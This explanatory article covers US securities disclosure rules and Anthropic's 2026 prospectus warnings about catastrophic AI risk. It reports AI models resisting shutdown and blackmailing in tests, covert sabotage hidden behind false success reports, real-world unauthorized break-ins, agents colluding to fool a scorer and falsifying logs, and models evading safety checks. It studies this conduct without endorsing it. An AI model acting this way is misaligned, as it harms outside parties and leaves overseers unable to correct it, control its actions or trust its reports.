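# Disclosure of catastrophic AI risk and self-preserving model behaviour in securities filings

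## What must a company tell investors about its risks?

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must publish an account of their business, finances and risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets, writes the rules for these documents and reviews many of them. Most companies list risks such as competition, lawsuits, hacking and the loss of key staff. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, also gave investors some less common warnings. It said that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks, and that AI models might resist attempts to shut them down. It did not say how much it spends on safety. How much investors can learn from such warnings depends first on what the law requires companies to disclose.

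Catastrophic risk here means the risk that an AI system contributes to mass casualties or very large damage, up to human extinction. Statutes set different thresholds. California's law on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Self-preserving behaviour means actions by a model that tend to keep it running or keep its access to tools and data, such as resisting shutdown, concealing information or blackmailing people. The term refers only to conduct and implies nothing about consciousness. The two overlap only in part, since a model could help someone build a weapon without resisting shutdown, or evade a shutdown command in a test without harming anyone.

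### Disclosure in place of approval

The Securities Act of 1933, which Congress passed after the crash of 1929, is often called the "truth in securities" law. Securities Lawyer 101, a law blog, lists its two objectives: to give investors important information about securities on offer, and to prohibit deceit and fraud in their sale. Neither objective involves judging the business, so a company may sell shares in a venture that will probably fail, at a price most analysts think absurd, if it tells buyers the truth. The cover of a US prospectus states that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, and the Act makes it unlawful to tell a buyer otherwise.

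Some American states once went beyond requiring disclosure and judged whether an offering was fair to buyers. In 1980 Massachusetts regulators kept individual investors in the state out of Apple's first share sale because they thought it too risky. Congress took that power away from the states in 1996 for shares listed on the main national exchanges, and regulation of large listings now relies almost entirely on disclosure.

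*SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, applies the principle to AI. The firm says that companies may take enormous financial risks but may not mislead investors about them, and that it is not the SEC's job to decide whether AI is a good investment or whether a company spends too much on data centres. The firm was writing about financial risk, but the same reasoning applies to physical danger. The SEC's concern is whether investors in Anthropic have an honest account of what they are buying, not whether Anthropic should build a technology that it describes as potentially catastrophic.

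### The filings

A company that wants to list its shares usually starts by filing a registration statement on Form S-1, which consists mainly of a prospectus for potential buyers. Once the shares trade, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires the company to report regularly. The annual report, Form 10-K, contains audited accounts, a description of the business and, for all but the smaller companies, a full set of risk factors, which are passages about what makes the investment speculative or risky. The company also files a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of the year. According to a drafting guide from Lexis Practice Advisor, the quarterly report need not repeat the risk factors but must include material changes in them. The company reports certain major events, such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive, on Form 8-K, normally within four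 business days.

A company must therefore revisit the warnings in its prospectus after it lists. If a developer lists its shares in the autumn and one of its models does something alarming in the spring, its lawyers and executives must decide whether the old wording still holds when they prepare the next quarterly report.

Regulation S-K, a set of SEC rules dating from 1982, governs the non-financial parts of all these forms. It covers the business description, executive pay, risk factors and many other topics, according to the Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K*. The provisions most relevant to catastrophic risk are Item 105, on risk factors, and Item 303, on management's analysis of the company's results.

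### Item 105: risk factors

Under Item 105, a company must discuss, under the caption "Risk Factors", the "material factors that make an investment in the registrant or offering speculative or risky". The registrant is the company that files. Broadly, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must organise the discussion logically under headings, give each risk a subcaption that adequately describes it, and explain concisely how the risk affects the company or the securities. A subcaption such as "Artificial intelligence" would be inadequate because a reader could not tell from it what might happen.

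The SEC adopted the "material" standard on 26 August 2020, with effect from 9 November. The predecessor rule, Item 503(c), called for the "most significant factors", as reproduced in an older guide from UTCLE, a legal education programme. The SEC also added two requirements to limit length. If the risk factors run past fifteen pages, the company must put a summary of no more than two pages near the front. Item 105 discourages including risks that could apply to any company or any offering, and a company that includes them must put them at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors". The SEC (2020) said it wanted disclosure that fits each company's circumstances, better readability, and less repetition and immaterial information.

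A materiality standard probably does not narrow disclosure by itself. A company could read "most significant" as permission to stop after its top ten risks, but a risk outside the top ten can still be material, such as a remote but ruinous event. For AI developers, the change from "most significant" to "material" probably strengthened the case for including catastrophic risk, though nothing suggests that the SEC had AI in mind.

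The rule on generic risks also applies differently to different companies. A supermarket chain that warns of an AI catastrophe is describing a danger common to every business, so the warning should go at the end of the risk section, if it appears at all. But a frontier developer's own product might cause the catastrophe, and the developer might face lawsuits, regulatory action and the loss of customers even if the harm fell far short of extinction.

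The 2020 reform failed to shorten filings. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled that as a commissioner in 2005 he had supported extending risk factors from prospectuses to annual and quarterly reports. He and his colleagues expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". The section is now on average one of the longest in a 10-K. After 2020 some companies may have trimmed it to stay under fifteen pages, but many more kept the long version and added a summary at the start, and at many large companies the section grew. Atkins called the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers".

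A company that has warned of a risk has a defence if the risk comes to pass and shareholders sue. Eric Juergens, a partner at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, compared risk factors to "a free insurance policy" in Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Liability law limits this protection, but companies still have such a strong incentive to include warnings that the mere presence of one is weak evidence of what executives believe. A paragraph on human extinction might reflect the founders' sincere fear, or it might equally be there because outside counsel saw no harm in adding it.

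Item 105 does not require a company to estimate a risk's probability or the potential loss, or to rank its risks against each other. A company can therefore comply fully without telling investors whether a danger has a one in ten or a one in a million chance of occurring. It also need not describe what it is doing about the risk, and SEC staff have often asked companies to cut reassuring language about safeguards from this part of a filing, on the ground that it dilutes the warning.

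### Item 303, and the duty to complete the picture

Management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) is the part of a filing in which executives explain the financial results. Item 303 also requires them to describe known trends and uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on revenue, income, cash or the need for capital.

In 1989 the SEC set out a test for applying this, and companies' lawyers still use it. Management first asks whether a known trend or event is reasonably likely to happen. If it is not, the company need not disclose it. If management cannot tell, it must assume that the trend or event will happen and assess the consequences objectively. It must then disclose the trend or event unless it concludes that a material effect is not reasonably likely.

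Item 303 differs from the risk-factor requirement and is stricter in one respect. It depends on what management knows, whereas a risk factor may concern something no one has yet observed. Suppose a developer's staff find in testing that a new model evades its monitoring software, and that the fix will probably delay a launch on which next year's sales depend. A general sentence about delays under "Risk Factors" would not satisfy Item 303, because this delay is a known uncertainty with a probable effect on revenue. Human extinction would rarely pass the first step of the test, because few executives would call it reasonably likely within any period the accounts cover. Executives who could not rule it out would have to go on to the second step, where the 1989 guidance gives little help with an event that would leave no financial results to discuss.

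Item 303 also contains a limited duty to use numbers. When a line in the accounts changes materially from one period to the next, management must describe the reasons "in quantitative and qualitative terms". The National Law Review's *A Practical Fix for a Common MD&A SEC Comment* reprints an exchange between SEC staff and a company that had reported a $221.8 million fall in operating income. The company had put figures on only two causes, an impairment charge of $53.6 million and $67.8 million of higher restructuring and related charges, which left about $100 million without a breakdown. SEC staff asked it to quantify each factor in future where possible. The company agreed to do so where it was "reasonably practicable", and explained that it had no mechanism for separating some causes from others. Because the duty applies to changes in the reported lines, a cost can go unmentioned if it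 has no line of its own and does not drive a material change in a larger one.

Two general rules supplement the specific disclosure items, and they may be the most consequential of the disclosure rules for a subject that no form mentions. Rule 408 under the 1933 Act covers registration statements, and Rule 12b-20 under the 1934 Act covers periodic reports. In almost identical wording, they require a company to add any further material information necessary to make the required statements, in the light of the circumstances, not misleading. Because this duty depends on what the company has already written, neither rule requires it to disclose everything important. If a developer writes that its models "may" resist shutdown, for example, a reader can ask whether that sentence is misleading without other facts the company knew at the time.

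### How a new listing goes through review

A company may send the SEC a draft registration statement confidentially. Staff in the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance read it and reply with a comment letter, usually within about a month. They may ask the company to clarify an accounting policy, back up a claim about its market or say more about a risk. The company answers and amends the draft, and this may happen several times. The company must file publicly at least 15 days before it begins its road show, the meetings at which it markets the shares. More amendments follow, including one with a price range. When staff have no further comments, the company asks the SEC to declare the registration statement effective. The company may complete sales only after the SEC does so. The SEC releases the comment letters and the replies no earlier than 20 business days after the effective date.

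Anthropic followed this path, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026). It submitted its first draft on 1 June 2026, amended it confidentially five times, filed publicly on 26 October and amended the filing again on 2 November. The table of its contractual obligations was blank in every version before the November amendment, which gave a total of $895.4 billion. That amendment also added third-quarter results. The SEC's accounting rules help to explain why, since the accounts to 30 June would generally have gone stale on 13 November.

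The analysts compared successive drafts to guess which changes the SEC staff had prompted. They concede that a company may also revise its text because its business has changed or its executives have reconsidered. Outsiders can't know whether anyone at the SEC questioned Anthropic about catastrophic risk until the comment letters come out, about a month after the first buyers get their shares.

Although SEC staff do not judge the merits of a business, their control over timing gives them leverage. In his February speech, Atkins criticized how they had used it in 2012, when the investment firm Carlyle proposed to go public with a clause that would have sent shareholder disputes to arbitration. Staff told the firm they would not declare its registration statement effective while the clause remained, and Carlyle removed it, even though no written rule supported the demand. In September 2025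 the Commission voted three to one to end the practice. A future SEC that wanted fuller disclosure of AI risk could press for it through comments long before it wrote a rule, though the present leadership has made clear that it dislikes unwritten requirements.

### No SEC rule names catastrophic AI risk

Regulation S-K has had an item on cybersecurity since 2023 but has none on AI, and no SEC rule or form lists catastrophic harm from AI, or a model's resistance to shutdown, as a subject that a company must address. David Woodcock, the SEC's enforcement director, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. EconoTimes' report of the interview, *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), noted that the earlier staff guidance on AI and a proposal from an SEC advisory committee were not Commission rules. Any duty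 a developer has to disclose catastrophic risk comes from Items 105 and 303 and the two general rules.

The SEC is reviewing Regulation S-K, and the direction is towards less disclosure. SEC Chair Atkins opened the review in January 2026. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complained that the regulation leads companies to disclose a great deal of plainly immaterial information along with the material, and he invited comments until 13 April. The SEC's regulatory agenda then set October as the target for a proposal titled "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices", according to Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026). In *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, lawyers at Hunton expected the proposal to deal with Regulation S-K and named risk factors as a possible topic.

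That proposal was late. Goodwin's *SEC Issues Proposal To Update Regulation Of Transfer Agents* (2026) records that at the end of August the SEC sent four projects to the White House office that reviews draft rules. The general overhaul was not among them. On 13 November the SEC (2026) did propose to rewrite one part of Regulation S-K, Item 402, which covers executive and director pay. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a survey of the whole programme by the law firm A&O Shearman dated 23 November, describes the line-by-line review of the regulation as still in progress and lists no proposed change to Item 105 or Item 303.

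Two of the ideas in Atkins's speech would bear on catastrophic risk if the SEC adopted them. One is a common list of risks that affect most companies, kept outside the annual report, which companies could refer to. The other is a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for companies that leave out the effects of publicised events reasonably likely to affect most businesses. A large-scale AI disaster would affect most businesses, so the supermarket could drop its paragraph without any loss to investors. A developer would have a much weaker claim to the same treatment, but the text of any rule would have to distinguish between suffering a general catastrophe and helping to cause one. Atkins offered the ideas to start a conversation, and neither is a formal proposal.

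The SEC's published proposals could matter sooner. In May 2026 it proposed to let companies file one semiannual report in place of three quarterly ones. A developer that did so would have fewer fixed dates to revise its risk factors, in a field where a few months can bring a new generation of models. Another proposal would raise the threshold for the fullest reporting duties from $700 million to $2 billion and give all newly public companies at least five years before those duties apply. A&O Shearman list the outside auditor's check on internal financial controls among the duties that would be lifted, and their description of the grace period implies that it would cover a newly listed AI developer of any size. Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026) reports considerable opposition to semiannual reporting but predicts that the SEC will adopt the rules soon.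 A&O Shearman expect final rules in early 2027 and doubt that all of the programme will survive a change of administration.

### Companies outside the system

These duties apply only when a company offers securities to the public, lists them on an exchange or acquires a large number of shareholders, however powerful its AI is. For a company with more than $10 million in assets, the shareholder threshold is usually 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. A developer that raises money from venture funds, large technology companies and sovereign investors can stay below those thresholds for years. OpenAI raised its money privately for its first decade, and Anthropic did the same from 2021 until its listing. Private companies may not lie to the investors who buy their shares, but they can give those investors their warnings confidentially, and the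 public has no right to read them.

Some AI developers are part of larger companies. Google DeepMind does not file its own 10-K, so investors learn about its risks from the filings of its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet's lawyers assess what is material for a company with an enormous advertising business. A company that sells little besides its AI model could therefore need to give a long warning about it, while a conglomerate could need only a sentence and a private laboratory nothing, even if the model and its behaviour in tests were the same.

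## What is known about AI models resisting shutdown or acting without authorization?

A lawyer drafting a warning that AI models might resist shutdown can draw on tests in invented settings, incidents in which models broke into real computer systems, and forecasts about future models. Nearly all the reported self-preserving behaviour comes from the tests. The real incidents harmed outside companies, but investigators found models going to extremes to complete or cheat at an assigned task, which is different from trying to stay switched on. The forecasts of human extinction rest mainly on the forecasters' judgment.

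### Blackmail and shutdown in tests

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often resorted to blackmail, threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did this in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

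The testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When it had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% blackmail rate therefore applies only when the model had no milder way to affect the outcome, and is not an estimate of how often it would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. In a few other runs, the model copied itself to a fictional outside server, generally when the scenario implied that someone was about to retrain it for plainly harmful purposes.

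Anthropic called such extreme actions rare and hard to elicit, though more common than in earlier models, and concluded that they posed no major new risk. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much scheming and deception in an early version that it advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic blamed most of this on the early version's tendency to obey harmful instructions, which it believed it had largely corrected before release.

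Anthropic then tried a similar scenario on models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, as Fortune (2025) reported. The 84% and 96% rates for Claude Opus 4 come from different versions of the test, so they don't show that the model got worse. In an even more extreme version, models could kill a company executive by cancelling an emergency alert, a set-up that Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived". The objection that the scenario forced the result applies to all these rates. But the study established that the behaviour was common across the industry, so a filing would be wrong to describe it as peculiar to one company's model.

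Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, ran a simpler shutdown experiment in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. A model could comply by requesting the next problem and letting the script run, which would leave the task unfinished.

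In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the researchers made clear that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

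Thorstad doubts that this is much evidence of a drive to survive. The models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Resisting would have harmed no one, and one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were clarified. He also cites a check by researchers at Google DeepMind, who eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Resistance also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have made a model bent on survival resist harder. Confusion about the instructions probably explains much of Palisade's result, but it explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, because that model kept resisting after the instructions had become fairly explicit.

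### Newer models and evaluation awareness

Some earlier models failed the blackmail test, but every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a 2026 account of how the company changed its training. This result covers only Anthropic's models, and the account gives reasons to be cautious about a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a failure rate close to zero after training on invented scenarios broadly similar to the test, yet it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic had better results when it trained models to advise a person facing an ethical dilemma, a situation quite unlike the test. It expects this training to carry over more widely, but concedes that its audits cannot yet rule out a model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

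In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested recent models from six developers in new scenarios and found that some still acted covertly. In one simulation, the model worked on a fictional research project and had already objected to an experiment that would remove its ability to say it withdrew consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of those. In one run it disabled the procedure, reported a successful result and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, acted covertly once. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, although many of them blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used covert sabotage in a scenario where an agent faced shutdown. The researchers were looking for failures and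 refined the scenario against particular models, so they warn against ranking developers by these rates.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes all such results harder to interpret. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a clean score is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. This recognition is sometimes visible, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. The model engaged in covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these numbers are too small to show whether awareness made a difference.

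A model can also show signs of being aware that it is being tested without saying so. The Jerusalem Post describes a technique that Anthropic uses to translate a model's internal numerical states into readable text. The translations indicated this unspoken awareness in 16% of trials of a destructive-coding test and 26% of cases on a standard set of programming problems, compared with under 1% in ordinary use. These percentages are rough because the translations can contain invented details.

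It is also unclear whether models' awareness of being tested makes them look safer or more dangerous than they are. The Jerusalem Post reported that in the earlier study across developers, models behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real, which would mean that tests understate the danger. But when Anthropic reconstructed one of its 2026 incidents as a simulation, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in reality than in the test. A company therefore can't correct for test awareness by simply adjusting its reported rates up or down.

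### Unauthorized actions in real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing the company's later technical report, states that the damage included a breach of OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic searched its own records in response to the disclosure and announced three break-ins on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth on 9 September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported after its own tests.

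| Model | Date of incident | Reported harm | First disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, mainly an internal one | July 2026 | Access to 41 Hugging Face servers, credentials and some internal data; four private code repositories copied; 956 secrets read inside OpenAI | 21 July 2026 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Break-ins at third parties | 9 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 or later | A real company's user data downloaded in bulk, and records deleted | 30 July 2026 |
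| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | Harmful software ran on 15 outside systems; access to a security company's database | 30 July 2026 |
| Internal Anthropic research model | April 2026 or later | Break-in at one company | 30 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5, tested by the UK institute | Not given | Unauthorized actions on the live internet | 4 August 2026 |

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing before release, Axios reported. According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, which would ordinarily include Google. In at least one case outside developers' tests, an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, apparently to make him change his mind,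 as Lynch and colleagues recount. None of the reported harm comes close to California's threshold for catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack is the easiest of these to mistake for self-preservation, because the agents cooperated and tried to cover their tracks. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks because of flaws in the test. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer worked.

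Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with self-protection. The agents did investigate how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified entries. They appear to have done this to get a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes actions that conflicted with the goals of the models' assigned tasks. METR's evidence is limited because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and because the volume of material forced the investigators to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable. Still, on METR's evidence, a warning that models may act outside their authorized limits describes the event better than a warning about resistance to shutdown.

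Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed within six weeks. All four occurred in tests where the model was wrongly told it had no internet access, and in July the company classed the first three as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. In September it withdrew much of that assessment because it now thought its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behaviour barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself once it identified its target as real, which Anthropic found somewhat reassuring in July, but it continued in most of the later reruns.

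Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight, and it believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its pre-release tests had not revealed the potential for misconduct this severe. In a simulation based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The company suspects that flawed training exercises that reward cheating contributed. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 such exercises. Anthropic reports that the model then broke out of simulated confinement and attacked simulated outside systems to get high scores. This supports the view that the underlying problem is an excessive drive to succeed at tasks, which could lead a model to resist shutdown whenever shutdown would stop the task.

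### Forecasts of extinction

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Coxon said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

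According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger said the risk from current models was low and that he feared systems that emerge when AI helps to build ever more capable successors. His estimate therefore depends on his expectations about how fast AI will improve itself and whether researchers will learn to control it in time. The blackmail rates can make those expectations more or less plausible, but nobody can derive a 10% chance of extinction from them.

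One argument for catastrophic risk is that staying in operation helps achieve almost any goal, so a capable system may resist shutdown whatever its goal is, and people could then fail to stop it when it becomes dangerous. Thorstad objects that a system may have several goals, including respect for human wishes, and that a catastrophe would defeat many of them. Showing that a system would resist shutdown even when its actions threatened everyone requires further assumptions about what it values and how strongly. He thinks the experiments give little support for that conclusion. His objection weakens the inference from today's tests to extinction, though it does not prove that future systems will be safe.

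Other well-known figures have given similar estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction. Their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they follow the same debate and have no past cases to check their estimates against. Axios notes that a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory.

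Critics accused Anthropic of using fear as marketing a few weeks before its expected share sale. Coxon denied that the warnings were a stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers voiced fear in private but softened their language in the press. Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called the warnings impossible to validate. That is true of the forecasts, but what a company's leaders privately believe is a matter of fact, and investors could compare those beliefs with what the leaders sign in a prospectus.

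## What did Anthropic tell investors in its 2026 prospectus?

Anthropic told potential investors that advanced AI could threaten humanity, that models might resist shutdown, and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a disaster. It stated some of these warnings as facts and others only as possibilities, which tell investors less. It also changed the wording in the autumn, when it replaced one version of the prospectus with another.

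### Versions, length and price

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, but released none of the text. Outsiders learned about the risk warnings on 28 September, when Reuters reviewed a later draft. In *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors and 48 pages on the business in a main body of 261 pages. The public filing of 26 October had 93 pages of risks out of 335, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

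| Date in 2026 | Version | Main facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | First confidential draft | Text not public at the time |
| 28 September | Later draft, seen by Reuters | About 80 of 261 main-body pages on risk |
| 26 October | Public Form S-1 | 93 of 335 pages on risk |
| 2 November | Amendment No. 1 | Third-quarter results; new warning about AI-accelerated progress |
| 17 November | Amendment No. 3 | 825 million shares at $70 to $78 |
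| 18 November | Final terms | 980 million shares at $83 |

Amendment No. 2 came between the two November amendments in the table. The price range comes from the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 18 November, the SEC declared the registration statement effective and Anthropic set the final price at $83, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together with a private placement to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the sale raised more than $107 billion, the most in history.

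The length of Anthropic's risk section is a poor measure of how much the company wrote about catastrophe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, charted the word counts of several technology listings. Anthropic's risk factors ran to about 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but those of Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, ran to 50,400. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary commercial risks, such as reliance on chips made in Taiwan, cloud providers that are also competitors, and changing regulation, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) therefore overstated the case when it described all 80 pages in the September draft as being about risks from the technology.

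### Catastrophic and existential risk

In the October filing, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization", as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It added that researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry had raised the concern too, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Another passage, reported in CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, describes a risk to "society" if AI is not developed and deployed responsibly.

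Anthropic therefore presented the catastrophe as a possibility, and the only fact it asserted was that people worry about it. Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warning gives no probability, and Item 105 did not require one. An investor who read only the warning could not tell whether Amodei shared the worry or only a few employees did.

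Anthropic said in general terms that failing to keep its AI safe could hurt its brand, finances and operating results. It said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would spot every capability it ought to restrict. It also warned that other developers might not take similar precautions. Lawyers use much the same wording about operating results for the loss of a customer. That wording suits a serious accident that the company survives, but it is badly inadequate for an existential catastrophe.

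### Resistance to shutdown and blackmail

According to Reuters, the September draft said Anthropic's models "could" exhibit self-preserving behaviour. Its examples were attempts to "resist shutdown" or "conceal or manipulate information", and behaviour "resembling blackmail". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* pointed out that developers had already reported such behaviour, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in tests the year before.

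News organizations disagree about whether the October filing said that existing AI models had shown self-preserving behaviour. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, had already exhibited behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic was describing advanced future systems and was not alleging that Claude currently behaves this way. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* supports Mills's account, but it relied on other reports, so it adds little evidence.

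Mills is probably right. Anthropic had published its blackmail results in 2025 and had no obvious reason to withhold them from investors. The prospectus may also have included a sentence about past tests near a longer passage about future systems, and IBTimes UK may have summarized only the longer passage. If Mills is right, the prospectus described past behaviour by 26 October. It might have done so in September as well, since Reuters quoted only fragments. The two reports therefore do not prove that Anthropic changed "could" to "have".

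Anthropic was more cautious in the summary at the front of the October filing, where it wrote that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Misaligned behaviour departs from what a model's developers or users intend. Many investors presumably did not read the 93 pages after the summary, and so would not have learned that the models had already behaved in such ways.

Anthropic said that if people believe its models manipulate users, the result could be public concern, regulatory scrutiny, litigation and damage to its reputation, whether or not real harm occurs. By that reasoning, newspaper coverage of a blackmail test is already a commercial risk, even though the engineer and the affair in the test are invented.

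Anthropic wrote much more plainly about the break-ins of 2026, disclosing as past fact that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic repeated its finding that the models had not pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) says the company offered the incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts autonomously.

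### Limits of testing and oversight

Anthropic told investors that its models had already become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It said that its ability to measure how well the models are aligned "may decline as a result". It also warned that models could do autonomous work faster than human reviewers could follow it.

This warning is consistent with the finding that the models in the break-ins had not tried to evade oversight, because the finding covers four incidents and the warning is about what models can do more generally. But the company's admission that it is getting worse at finding evasion is a reason for investors to give that reassurance less weight.

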